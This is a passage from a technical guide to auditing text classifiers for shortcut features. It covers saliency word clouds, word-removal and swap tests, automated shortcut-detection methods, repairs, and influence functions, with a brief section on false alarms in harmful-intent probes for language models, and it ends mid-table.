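The rows with random words are the most useful for an audit, because no saliency method affects them. With 40 random words, recognition on AG News fell from 73 for correctly classified texts to 24 for misclassified ones, about what random guessing among four classes would give. On IMDB it fell from 54 to 38. The misclassified texts must therefore have been harder to recognise from their words, regardless of how the classifier used them. Some of the misclassified AG News articles may fit two classes equally well or have the wrong label.

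Recognition also fell sharply for the words the saliency methods chose. Lu and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of the texts and partly to the classifier's failure to give high scores to words that point to the true class. They conclude that saliency methods are effective for misclassified texts because the methods expose this failure.

The results fit that conclusion but don't establish it. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should often lead readers to the same wrong class, and a useless explanation should leave them unable to decide. Both outcomes reduce the number of texts that workers label correctly. Lu and colleagues report how often workers found the true label, but how often they chose the classifier's predicted class would be more relevant to an audit. If the classifier labels a negative review positive and its top words are "Spielberg" and "masterpiece",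 a worker who answers "positive" has understood the classifier's mistake.

Integrated gradients on AG News is the exception. Its top five words led workers to the true class for 50 of the 100 misclassified articles. The highest-scoring words apparently included evidence for the right class, so an auditor can't assume that every prominent word in an error cloud helped cause the errors. With 40 words, workers chose the true class for only 26 articles. Lu and colleagues note that extra words can mislead readers who had already guessed correctly, which is a reason to use few words per text.

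### False alarms tied to vocabulary

Safety filters for language models have a similar problem with false positives. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations while it processes a conversation. Some of these probes flag conversations about biological weapons. The evidence comes from the probes' token-by-token outputs and their performance on test sets, not from gradient saliency.

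He and colleagues found that the probes often flag harmless text that contains sensitive biological terms. In one case, a novelist wanted a name for a fictional disease and asked whether "Neo-Ebola" was too close to the real virus. An existing probe flagged the request. Most of the probes also flagged requests for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a computer game about spreading a disease.

The researchers built a test set of 448 harmless prompts based on 64 biological terms to measure the effect. A language model wrote the prompts from 12 everyday templates, such as crossword clues, typo corrections and translations. A second model rated how suspicious each prompt looked, and the researchers kept only those with the lowest rating. All the probes did worse on this set than on the ordinary biological test sets. A language model fine-tuned as a classifier showed a comparable drop, so the weakness isn't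 limited to small probes.

More training data may not be enough to solve the problem. He and colleagues point out that earlier work still had false positives even though its training data included a substantial amount of harmless text from the field. They partly blame the way probes combine evidence, which lets a few high-scoring tokens determine the result.

An ordinary comparison of false and true positives could easily miss this kind of shortcut. Harmful requests contain the same terms as harmless expert discussions, so the terms would be prominent among the true positives. If the harmless test texts are mostly everyday conversations, few will contain the terms, and almost every text flagged because of them will be harmful. "Ebola" is then like "10" in the film reviews. The problem becomes visible only when the test set includes enough harmless texts with the same vocabulary.

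### From pattern to next test

The table lists common patterns for one predicted class, using the positive class of film reviews where possible. None of them proves that the classifier relies on a shortcut, and the last column gives the check that would best distinguish a shortcut from the alternatives.

| Pattern seen | Likely meaning | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| A name such as "Spielberg" is salient in a much larger share of wrong predictions than right ones | The classifier uses a cue that fails on the test set | Replace the name in the misclassified reviews and see whether the prediction changes |
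| "10" is salient mostly in right predictions | The classifier may use a shortcut that also holds on the test set | Change the rating so that it contradicts the prose, or use reviews from a source without ratings |
| "Superb" is salient about equally often in right and wrong predictions | The word is probably ordinary evidence for the class | Try reviews in which the context reverses its meaning |
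| "Reuters" or a weekday is prominent for several classes | The token may come from the text format, count against another class, or belong to a longer shortcut | Read example sentences, then remove the whole dateline or phrase |
| "Tedious" is salient in false positives | The word may have opposed the wrong prediction | Mask it and see whether the probability of "positive" rises |
| "But" or "although" is salient mostly in wrong predictions | The misclassified reviews may simply be harder | Compare them with right predictions for reviews of similar length and difficulty |
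| A rare word is salient in three reviews, all misclassified | Chance is a sufficient explanation | Look for the word in new labelled texts |
| A sensitive term is prominent among correct alarms, and few harmless test texts contain it | The test set can't show whether the term alone sets off the alarm | Collect or write harmless texts that contain the term |

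## Testing whether a salient word is a shortcut

When "Spielberg" stands out in a word cloud, the auditor has to find out whether the classifier depends on the name and whether it should. A high saliency score is some evidence of dependence, but not evidence that the dependence is a fault, because "superb" and "Spielberg" can have the same score. The auditor can test dependence by changing the word and running the classifier again. To judge whether the classifier should use the word, the auditor needs evidence from people who know the task, from other kinds of text, or from edits that preserve the meaning.

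### Removing, swapping and inserting the word

There are three useful edits:

- Remove the word from texts that contain it, by deleting it or putting the mask token in its place.
- Swap it for a comparable word, such as another director's name.
- Insert it into texts of the other class that don't contain it.

Removing the word shows whether predictions depend on it, and inserting it shows whether it can change a prediction that the rest of the text supports. Swapping it for another word keeps the sentence grammatical, but the new word has associations of its own. If "Lee" replaces "Spielberg" and the prediction turns negative, the classifier may be reacting to "Lee", so the auditor should try many names. In the example from Wang and colleagues, the prediction also turns negative with "Scott".

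Swapping a word can have a much larger effect than deleting it, as it did with the numeric ratings in film reviews. A reversed rating removes the original evidence, as deletion does, but also adds evidence for the other class.

For each edit, the auditor should record both the average change in the predicted probability and the share of predictions that flip, because either can mislead alone. A prediction at 0.51 flips after a tiny change, while one that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 doesn't flip. Changes in probability also understate large effects on confident predictions. A fall from 0.999 to 0.98 looks negligible but lowers the logit by 3.0, whereas a fall from 0.6 to 0.4 lowers it by only 0.8.

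Masking and insertion tests need a control, because removing any word can damage a text enough to change the prediction, as in the deletion tests of saliency methods. In an invented example, masking "Spielberg" in 40 reviews flips 7 predictions. The auditor then masks 20 other surnames, chosen at random from those that occur in about 40 reviews each. If none flips more than 2 predictions, "Spielberg" ranks first of 21, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. For insertion, the control is the same sentence with another name, such as "Jones directed it" instead of "Spielberg directed it".

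*Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which removing and inserting words support the same conclusion. A BERT classifier correctly labels an Amazon review negative, but LIME gives the highest scores to words such as "back", "the", "anything" and "through". Removing some of these words flips the prediction to positive, although the review still contains "too slow" and "give up". Inserting "back", "through" and "anything" into a positive review flips that prediction to negative. This is good evidence that the words matter in these two reviews, but it doesn't show how often they matter or whether other common words would have had the same effect.

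### When several words support the same prediction

Removing one word may not reveal a shortcut if another word is enough for the same prediction, as in the saturated classifier with two interchangeable words. Suppose a review mentions "Spielberg" and "Oscar", and the classifier gives it a 0.97 probability of being positive. Masking "Spielberg" lowers this to 0.96, masking "Oscar" lowers it to 0.95, and masking both lowers it to 0.58. The joint fall of 0.39 is far larger than the 0.03 total of the separate falls, so either word alone was enough to keep the probability high.

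Testing every combination of words soon becomes impractical, since five words have 31 non-empty combinations and twenty have more than a million. A faster procedure is to mask the most salient word, recompute the scores, and repeat until the prediction flips. As a control, the auditor masks random groups of the same number of words. The auditor can also start with words that are often salient in the same texts, such as the parts of "3 out of 10".

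In *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023) mask the words with the lowest integrated-gradients scores first and stop when the label flips. The words left just before the flip form the candidate group. In one of their examples, "don't" and "like" remain, and the classifier still predicts "negative". A single-word list would show these two words separately. As with the leftover words in Feng and colleagues' experiments, the group is only a candidate until the auditor has tested it in complete texts. If the label never flips, the method returns the last word left, which may mean nothing.

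Joint removal can credit a word with the effect of the other words removed with it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava removed interjections together with other patterns from online comments, and the average probability of "toxic" fell by 24 percentage points in one BERT model. When they removed only the interjections, the effect was not statistically significant ($p = 0.068$). An auditor should report both results, since removing a word alone may understate its influence and joint removal may overstate it.

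### From salient words to likely shortcuts

Wang and colleagues automated the search for words that a classifier uses but shouldn't. They use three stages, and human judges check the results.

The first stage extracts important words. For each token, they take the attention weight with which BERT's last layer uses it to build the vector for classification. They multiply this weight by the predicted probability, give it a minus sign if the prediction is negative, and average over the corpus. After dividing by the total over all words, they have a score $I_t$ for each word $t$, which they adjust for rarity:

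$$\hat{I}_t = \log I_t - \frac{\lambda}{\log(1 + c_t)}$$

$c_t$ is the word's frequency and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\lambda = 4$, the penalty is 5.8 for a word that occurs once and 0.9 for a word that occurs 100 times. The paper describes the method as not very sensitive to $\lambda$, but the top 50 words for $\lambda = 4$ and $\lambda = 10$ overlap by only 56%. The logarithm is also undefined when $I_t$ is negative. This may be why the top words listed for film reviews, such as "terrific" and "heartfelt", are all praise. A separate list for each predicted class would be safer.

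In the second stage, they run the same classifier on another dataset, rescale both sets of scores to between 0 and 1, and subtract the second set from the first. "Great" is important in both film and restaurant reviews, so its scores largely cancel out. "Spielberg" is important only in film reviews, so it ranks at the top. "Ambitious" also ranks at the top because it rarely occurs in restaurant reviews, even though it is a fair reason to call a film good. Ravuru and Srivastava add that this comparison requires a second dataset without the shortcut. Such a dataset is hard to find if the shortcut comes from a common way of collecting data, such as asking crowd workers to write contradictions.

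The third stage should separate genuine sentiment words, such as "ambitious", from shortcuts, such as "Spielberg". It replaces each word with synonyms or related terms from word embeddings and two knowledge bases, then measures how much accuracy changes. A close synonym of a genuine sentiment word should have almost the same effect, while a shortcut may depend on one particular word. In a complaint about bread going stale, changing "bread" to "loaf" turned the prediction from negative to positive. In a favourable review of a remote control, changing "iPhone" to "ipod" turned it from positive to negative.

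The results of these swaps can be hard to interpret. "Keep loaf I made fresh" isn't grammatical, and the odd wording may have contributed to the flip. A stable prediction after a synonym swap also doesn't rule out a shortcut. Tung and colleagues replaced ten of the suspicious words in their negative review with synonyms, such as "by" for "through", and the prediction stayed the same, even though deleting some of the original words had flipped it.

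To check each stage, Wang and colleagues showed crowd workers a word with sample sentences and asked whether the word determined the sentiment. Three workers judged each word, with good agreement (intraclass correlation 0.72). The table gives the share of listed words that the workers considered shortcuts.

| Words left after | SST2, top 10 | SST2, top 50 | Yelp, top 10 | Yelp, top 50 | Kitchen products, top 10 | Kitchen products, top 50 |
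|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Comparison of datasets | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Synonym swaps | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For film reviews, synonym swaps made the biggest difference, but about two thirds of the final 50 words were still false alarms. The perfect score for kitchen products is less impressive than it looks, because the list consists largely of words like "utensils" and brand names like "Pyrex", which don't express sentiment. The workers judged only whether a word ought to matter, so they would presumably have accepted "the" as a shortcut too.

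Another problem with the restaurant list is that it includes "burgers" and "pancakes". The classifier had trained only on film reviews, so it can't have learned these words from a correlation in restaurant reviews.

A better test used short biographies of surgeons and physicians. Other researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from this dataset to encourage classifiers to rely on gendered words, so the expected answer was known in advance, much as with a planted shortcut. From a list of 12 words that a fair classifier should ignore, six appeared in the top ten, including "she" and "his", and nine appeared in the top 50.

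Replacing attention with integrated gradients in the first stage made little difference. The final share of shortcuts in the top 50 rose from 0.32 to 0.34 for SST2 and from 0.56 to 0.60 for Yelp.

### Sentiment words that fail in another domain

The comparison of datasets is designed to discard words like "worst" and "excellent". Haraguchi and colleagues think this is a mistake, because a classifier may need the word "good" and still be wrong to rely on it alone. Joshi and colleagues distinguish necessity from sufficiency for the same reason.

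They replace human judgement with performance on other data. A group of words counts as a shortcut for a label if it meets three conditions:

1. The classifier predicts the label for more than 50% of the texts from another domain that contain the words.
2. In the original domain, when the classifier predicts the label for texts with these words, it is right more than 70% of the time.
3. In the other domain, its F1 score on texts with these words is more than 5 points lower than its score on all texts.

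They applied this to RoBERTa classifiers for tweets and MNLI sentence pairs. The other domains were Amazon reviews and ANLI, a harder set of sentence pairs.

| Words and predicted label | Predictions with that label, other domain | Correct, original domain | Change in F1, other domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "worst", negative | 97.5% | 81.7% | −25.4 |
| "Excellent", positive | 96.2% | 100.0% | −7.2 |
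| "never" in the hypothesis, contradiction | 80.3% | 99.3% | −9.0 |
| "soon" in the hypothesis, neutral | 64.1% | 100.0% | −6.5 |

The finding about "soon" was new, and the one about "never" confirmed earlier work. The sentiment words may reflect a difference between the datasets. Many neutral Amazon reviews contain both praise and criticism, and the classifier seems to pick up only one of them. This is a real fault, but removing "worst" from the training data would be a poor way to fix it.

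The three conditions don't show that the word caused the errors, because this part of the method doesn't change any texts. Reviews containing "worst" may be harder to classify for other reasons. The result is most useful for choosing words for a swap test.

### Labelled words and class keywords

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a second classifier to tell genuine words from spurious ones, using examples that people had labelled. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, point out the drawback that people have to do this labelling. Unlike comparing datasets, though, the method doesn't need a second domain.

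TOKI, a method by Tung and colleagues, avoids labelling words by using word embeddings to check whether the words that contributed most to a prediction are related in meaning to the class. The relation can be indirect. For example, "extension" isn't close to "computer", but it is close to "file", which is close to "computer". TOKI therefore collects keywords for each class and accepts a prediction if it is based mainly on them.

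TOKI was compared with human judgements of about 8,000 predictions, and its reported accuracy was 142% higher than that of a baseline that trusted confident predictions. If this refers to ordinary accuracy, the baseline was right at most 41% of the time, since 2.42 times its accuracy can't exceed 100%. That is easy to beat on a yes-or-no question, where random guessing would be right about half the time. The comparison does show that a classifier's confidence is a bad guide to whether it used sensible words.

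TOKI measures plausibility, so its results depend on the quality of the explanation it starts from. Word embeddings may also link identity terms with insults, and TOKI would then fail to flag the shortcut that an auditor of a toxicity classifier is looking for. It assesses only correct predictions, so an auditor has to examine the errors separately.

### Patterns proposed by a language model

*UNMASK*, published in August 2026, starts without saliency scores. Ravuru and Srivastava gave the language model GPT-4o small batches of training texts without their labels and asked it for surface patterns. It wrote each pattern as a line of Python code, such as a check for "no" or "never" in the hypothesis. The procedure then has four steps:

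1. Merge duplicates and correct faulty code, using a second language model, Qwen3-32B, as the checker.
2. Run the code on 5,000 training texts, keep patterns that correlate with a label, and confirm the correlation on texts held back for this purpose.
3. Find texts that contain the pattern but have a different label, and check whether the classifier wrongly predicts the associated label more often than it does when the pattern is absent.
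4. Have GPT-4o rewrite texts to remove the pattern while keeping their correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without being told what it should be.

GPT-4o was not allowed to substitute a synonym. Replacing "never" with another negation would leave the shortcut in place. Wang and colleagues' third stage has the opposite rule because it serves a different purpose.

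For each pair of texts, they compute

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid \text{edited text}) - p(y \mid \text{original text})$$

where $y$ is the label associated with the pattern. A pattern counts as used if the average probability falls by more than 3 percentage points and the fall is statistically significant.

For MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and the ten highest-ranked of those remaining went on to the third step. All ten passed that step for both BERT and RoBERTa, including the patterns that the later rewrites did not confirm. So a classifier can make more errors when a pattern is present without clear evidence that the pattern causes them.

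The table shows some of the results. The average changes appear to be for BERT.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Pairs tested | Average change, points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing", in the two sentences | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
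| "Is" or "there" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The last row is weak evidence that BERT ignores the pattern. The average fall was larger than for a pattern that passed, but with only 27 pairs, the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. Nearly every text that fits this pattern also fits the broader pattern of opposite absolutes, which BERT did use, so BERT probably does not ignore the narrower one. An auditor should report the number of edited texts with every negative result.

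The edits seem good. A human reviewer checked 100 of them and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 had lost the pattern. One full MNLI run cost about $10 in language model fees.

On CivilComments, six of the ten patterns contained identity terms, and together they covered six of the dataset's eight identities. The ten words with the strongest statistical association were all insults and covered none of the identities. Removing the patterns lowered the probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 points, far more than the average effect of 0.06 that Ebert and colleagues got by inserting identity terms. The classifiers and data differ, but part of the gap is probably because the rewrites can remove insults along with identity terms. If a comment contains both "muslim" and "idiot", the rewrite removes both, and the whole change is attributed to the pattern for religion.

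Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect. The procedure lists them as spurious, but an insult is surely a reason to call a comment toxic. The edits can confirm that a classifier depends on a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether that dependence is appropriate.

For sentiment, the procedure confirmed no shortcuts. It proposed words like "terrible" and "superb", but removing them while preserving the sentiment changed the average probability by less than one point on both SST2 and IMDB. BERT may still use these words, since the rewritten reviews express the same opinion and the classifier can use other evidence for it. The test is useful here because it avoids flagging ordinary sentiment words as shortcuts, although this experiment used only one training run.

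The IMDB results also show why saliency is still useful. Clustering by gradient norm had isolated many numeric ratings, the best-known shortcut in that dataset, but none of the ten selected patterns involved them. The language model may have missed the ratings, or they may have ranked too low because the selection favours patterns that cover many texts. A rare name like "Spielberg" would also rank low.

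Ravuru and Srivastava compared their procedure with word associations and with unfiltered suggestions from a language model, but not with saliency, so they don't show that the procedure finds more than a list of salient words would. Its proposals are most useful for patterns that span two sentences or depend on length. For single words, it is better to take candidates from both the procedure and saliency, then test them with the rewrites.

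### Repairing the classifier by masking or rebalancing

The simplest repair is to mask the shortcut words, either when the classifier runs or in the training texts before retraining. When Wang and colleagues masked them in the training texts, a classifier for kitchen products improved from 71.5% to 72.8% on film reviews. A film-review classifier went from 87.4% to 87.7% on kitchen products and from 84.3% to 84.1% on electronics, so masking made little difference.

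For the biographies, masking in training reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 5.5 points to 0.9, but it did so by making the classifier less accurate for both groups. Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 92.4% for women and from 94.0% to 93.3% for men. Masking in both training and use kept overall accuracy at 97.3% but left a gap of 4.6 points.

Rebalancing keeps the words but changes how often they occur with each label. Dixon and colleagues did this by adding harmless comments with identity terms. Ravuru and Srivastava used their patterns to select equal numbers of texts with and without each pattern for every label, then retrained only BERT's last layer. On CivilComments, accuracy for the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study that used hand-labelled groups reached 70.1% for the worst group.

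The same repair failed on MNLI, where it lowered BERT's accuracy by 3.4 points without making the model more robust. A better repair trains the main model together with a small model that is given only the shortcut patterns, and gives less weight to examples in which those patterns are common for the label. It raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test set of sentence pairs designed to defeat the word-overlap shortcut, and lowered its accuracy on MNLI by at most 1.2 points. Because a repair can fail or reduce accuracy, the auditor has to test the repaired model as carefully as the original.

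### Disabling features chosen from word clouds

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) let people switch off parts of a classifier after looking at word clouds. The classifiers were convolutional networks, an older type of model that detects short phrases. Each network turned a text into 30 numbers, called features, and used them to choose a class. The word cloud for each feature showed the phrases that activated it most, as identified by layer-wise relevance propagation.

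Crowd workers saw each cloud and chose the class it suggested. If the majority didn't choose the class for which the network used the feature, the researchers disabled the feature and retrained the last layer. The workers' judgements helped identify which features were useful. In a preliminary study on restaurant reviews, disabling the ten features they rated highest reduced the network's performance much more than disabling the ten they rated lowest.

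One network that classified newsgroup posts as about Christianity or atheism had learned to treat the names of frequent posters, such as "Keith" and "Schneider", as signs of atheism. Disabling an average of 14 of the 30 features lowered its F1 score on newsgroup posts from 0.853 to 0.828, but raised it on web pages about religion from 0.731 to 0.799.

The workers' choices reduced gender bias for biographies of surgeons and nurses, where a measure of unequal false-negative rates fell from 0.338 to 0.149, but increased it for abusive language. Many of the abusive-language features responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are abusive and also mention women, so workers judged the features relevant and kept them. A stricter rule, which disabled every feature with gendered words, removed 18 of the 30 features and most of the measured bias, but also lowered the F1 score on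 the original dataset by 4%.

A word cloud can therefore help people repair a classifier if the feature it describes captures only the shortcut. If the feature also captures good evidence, disabling it removes that evidence too. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also note that BERT has 768 features before its last layer, so people would have many word clouds to inspect.

### Keeping words close to their original meaning

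Chew and colleagues try to prevent the shortcut from forming. They created a biased set of Amazon reviews in which every review with "book" was positive and every review with "movie" was negative, and trained RoBERTa on it. They then compared the model's last-layer vectors for single words before and after training. The nearest neighbours of "movie" changed from words like "film" and "music" to words like "flawed" and "disappointing", so the model had come to represent "movie" much as it represents real criticism.

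To measure this, they define a spurious score for each word:

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left| f^*(\mathcal{N}_i^{0}) - f^*(\mathcal{N}_i) \right|$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_i^{0}$ and $\mathcal{N}_i$ are the word's $i$-th nearest neighbours before and after training, $K$ is 100, and $f^*$ is the probability of the positive class from a reference classifier trained on unbiased data. The score for "movie" was 67.4% after biased training and 0.09% after unbiased training. "Film", which had no artificial link to a label, scored 0.03% both times.

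Their repair limits how far training can move the model from its original state. One version adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\mu \sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2$$

where $\theta_{0,i}$ and $\theta_i$ are the model's parameters before and after the change, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. Another version penalises changes in the output vectors. Two more leave the original parameters fixed and train only a last layer, or a last layer plus some extra input vectors (prompt tuning).

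The table gives accuracy on biased test data and on unbiased texts that contain one of the shortcut words. In the toxicity data, the shortcut word was "people".

| Training | Reviews, biased | Reviews, unbiased | Toxicity, biased | Toxicity, unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 53.3% | 86.5% | 50.3% |
| Last layer only | 89.5% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| Penalty on output vectors | 92.9% | 85.7% | 78.9% | 73.4% |
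| Penalty on parameters | 95.3% | 91.3% | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| Prompt tuning | 94.2% | 92.9% | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Ordinary, with unbiased data | 94.8% | 95.6% | 85.2% | 82.2% |

The penalty on parameters recovers most of the lost accuracy with little downside, and it doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut in advance. But these correlations were artificial and held without exception. The method also relies on the original language model being free of the bias, so it can't remove associations that existed before the classifier was trained.

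The same score can help find natural shortcuts. Chew and colleagues had no unbiased data, so they used the suspect classifier itself as the reference. Human judges accepted 53% of the top 50 words for SST2 as shortcuts, compared with 32% for Wang and colleagues' method, although different people judged each method. One accepted word was "not", which a sentiment classifier needs, so masking every word on such a list would do harm.

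### When removing a word's influence costs accuracy

A shortcut raises accuracy wherever its correlation holds. Suppose 100 reviews mention Spielberg, and the verdict is clear from the prose in 80 and ambiguous in 20. If 18 of the ambiguous reviews are positive, a classifier that labels all 20 positive because of the name gets 98 of the 100 right, while one that guesses on those 20 gets about 90. In a new source with the same split but only 4 positive reviews among the ambiguous ones, the classifier that uses the name gets 84 right. Removing the shortcut therefore lowers accuracy by about 8 points on the first source and raises it by about 6 on the second.

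The auditor should therefore expect a small loss on the original test set, which may be a sign that the repair worked. The newsgroup classifier lost 2.5 points of F1 on its own data and gained 6.8 on web pages. To judge the repair, the auditor needs texts in which the correlation is absent or reversed. The auditor should also check the results for each group separately, because a better average can hide a loss for one group, as the biographies show.

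A loss of accuracy is harder to justify when the word is also good evidence. Ravuru and Srivastava tried repairing an IMDB classifier for the sentiment-word patterns that their edits had failed to confirm. Retraining the last layer lowered accuracy only from 92.1% to 91.9%, but erasing the patterns' directions from the model's internal vectors lowered it to 72.2%. Accuracy also fell on three other sentiment datasets, so the lost information was useful beyond IMDB. For a word like "not" or "amazing", a better repair is to add training texts in which the context reverses the word's usual effect, so that the classifier still uses the word but learns when that effect doesn't hold.

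## Shortcuts that salient words do not show

Suppose a natural language inference classifier predicts entailment whenever at least four fifths of the words in the hypothesis also occur in the premise. Given the premise "The doctor by the lake thanked the pilot", it correctly predicts entailment for "The doctor thanked the pilot" but wrongly predicts it for "The pilot thanked the doctor". A faithful saliency method may give high scores to "doctor", "thanked" and "pilot" in both pairs. Other pairs contain different words, so a list of the highest-scoring words from thousands of pairs would contain hundreds of ordinary nouns and verbs. The list would not show the overlap rule, because the rule depends on a relation between two sentences and the list contains only individual words.

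Suppose each word is salient in 40% of the sentence pairs where both sentences contain it, and in 5% of the pairs where only one does. If half of each word's pairs are of each kind, every word is salient in 22.5% of its pairs, so none stands out. The auditor can recover the difference by averaging shared and unshared tokens separately. This uses the existing saliency scores, but the auditor has to think of overlap first.

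### Patterns lost in a word list

| Pattern | Example | What the word list contains | A way to see the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | Whichever of two planted words comes first decides the label | Both words, without their order | Swap the two words |
| Position | "No" matters only in the hypothesis | "No", averaged over both sentences | Make a separate list for each sentence |
| Length | The length of the hypothesis affects the label | No consistent word | Lengthen or shorten texts without changing their meaning |
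| Overlap | Shared words lead to "entailment" | Many ordinary words with similar scores | Mark each token as shared or not |
| Sentence structure | A comma, any two words, then "in" | The comma and "in" | Count sequences of word types |

A classifier's reliance on text length is especially hard to detect with gradients. If a classifier only counted tokens, its output would not depend on the token embeddings, so every gradient would be zero. A real classifier that relied mostly on length would still have small gradients from other features, and some word would still rank first after the gradients were normalised within each text.

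One user of *ShortcutLens* (2022), a tool for exploring datasets, found the structural example in sentences labeled "false", which apparently means ungrammatical. In 13 of the 15 matching sentences, "this girl" came right after the comma, so the sentences were probably variants of one another. A model trained on this data may or may not use the pattern.

A list of salient words can miss even a shortcut made of words if the shortcut is spread across many phrases. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) sorts text shortcuts into occurrence, style and concept. In one of its occurrence shortcuts, "honestly" or a phrase with the same meaning, such as "frankly speaking", appears with a positive label. If the shortcut is split among ten such phrases, each may be too rare to meet the list's minimum frequency. Ravuru and Srivastava describe patterns with programs that can express length and overlap,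 but they acknowledge that the programs cannot express topic or style.

### Tracing a prediction to training examples

Another approach is to find the training examples that led to a prediction. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) compared this with gradient saliency in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*. They suspected that highlighting words works better for sentiment classification, where single words often decide the label, than for natural language inference.

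An influence function estimates how a prediction would change if one training example had slightly more weight in training. The influence of training example $z_i$ is

$$I(z_i) = \nabla_\theta L_{\hat{y}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L(z_i)$ is the loss on the training example, and $L_{\hat{y}}$ is the loss on the test text with the predicted label treated as correct. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive score means the example supports the prediction, so removing it should make the model less confident.

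The formula is exact only under conditions that BERT doesn't meet, so Han and colleagues checked it by retraining. Removing the most supportive tenth of the training examples lowered average confidence by 6.0 percentage points for sentiment and 11.6 for inference. Removing a random tenth lowered it by 1.7 points for sentiment and raised it by 0.1 for inference. The scores were therefore informative, but computing them for one test text took about ten minutes on a graphics card, even with only 10,000 training examples.

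The researchers trained one BERT classifier on film reviews from SST2 and another on sentence pairs from MNLI. They explained predictions for 50 SST2 reviews and 30 pairs from HANS, the test set designed to defeat the overlap shortcut. They scored tokens by gradient times input, deleted one token from each text, and recomputed the influence of each training example on the prediction. The table gives the share of the ten most influential training examples that remained in the top ten after the deletion.

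| Deleted token | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 65.2% | 46.0% |
| Median score | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| Lowest (most negative) score | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Han and colleagues expected that deleting the highest-scoring token would cause the largest change, since that token should support the prediction most. They found this for sentiment but not for inference. In a second test, training examples that contained the highest-scoring token were more influential than others for sentiment, but the trend was reversed for inference. They conclude that the two methods agree on sentiment but not on inference.

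The table supports a narrower conclusion, that for inference the size of the scores was informative but the sign was not. Deleting the token with the highest or lowest score changed the influential examples far more than deleting the token with the median score. Gradient times input also did badly on planted shortcuts in BERT, so the formula may partly explain the poor result. Unlike the HANS pairs, the sentiment texts also came from the same source as the training data.

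The influential examples did reveal a possible shortcut that highlighted words could not. The classifier correctly predicted that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager". The training pairs that most supported this prediction were about unrelated topics (having fun, a president's mother and price caps), but in each pair the two sentences shared words. The model may therefore have reached the right answer through word overlap, without understanding the passive.

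To measure this, Han and colleagues plotted the overlap in each training pair against the pair's influence and fitted a parabola. A positive quadratic coefficient means overlap is high among both the most supportive and the most opposing examples. The average coefficient, in thousandths, was 3.28 for HANS pairs predicted as entailment and 3.30 for those predicted as non-entailment, so overlap seemed to matter in both cases. For 50 ordinary MNLI pairs, it was 0.65. When they added "not" to HANS hypotheses, the coefficient for overlap fell from 3.05 to 0.53, and the one for negation rose from −1.13 to 0.27.

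Han and colleagues call such a pattern a necessary but not sufficient sign that the model uses a shortcut. They also knew about the overlap shortcut from earlier work, so the experiment doesn't show that an auditor would have found it unprompted.

### Highlighting words in the training examples

Influential examples can be long, and the reader has to work out what they have in common. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore combined the two methods, first finding the training examples that most affected a prediction and then highlighting the tokens responsible. One version takes the gradient of the influence score with respect to the training example's embeddings.

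This helps with overlap because only some words are shared in ordinary training pairs, so a highlight on the shared ones is informative. In HANS, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, so even a perfect saliency method could only highlight everything.

When the model wrongly predicted entailment for a HANS pair, researchers checked whether the top token from the retrieved training pairs occurred in both sentences. It did in 38–40% of cases when they retrieved pairs by influence, and in 72–81% when they retrieved pairs whose internal vectors resembled the test pair's. The random baseline was 17%. Much of the gain may come from the retrieval, because almost any token in a pair with high overlap would occur in both sentences. Retrieval by influence alone, with every token weighted equally, reached 32%.

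The method also revealed a structural pattern in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. For questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?", the most influential training examples tended to have the same form. Pezeshkpour and colleagues then reworded the test questions. Changing them to "Is X and Y the same?", which should not affect the answer, flipped 10% of the model's answers. Changing them to "Is X different from Y?", which should reverse every answer, flipped only 23%. A list of salient words might have included "same", but it wouldn't have shown that the model largely ignored the reversal in meaning.

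Nine graduate students tested the explanations on film-review classifiers with planted adjectives, first names or pronouns. Each student saw ten misclassified reviews per task and could try new texts on the model.

| Explanation | Planted words identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Influential training examples | 3.7% | 8.0 minutes |
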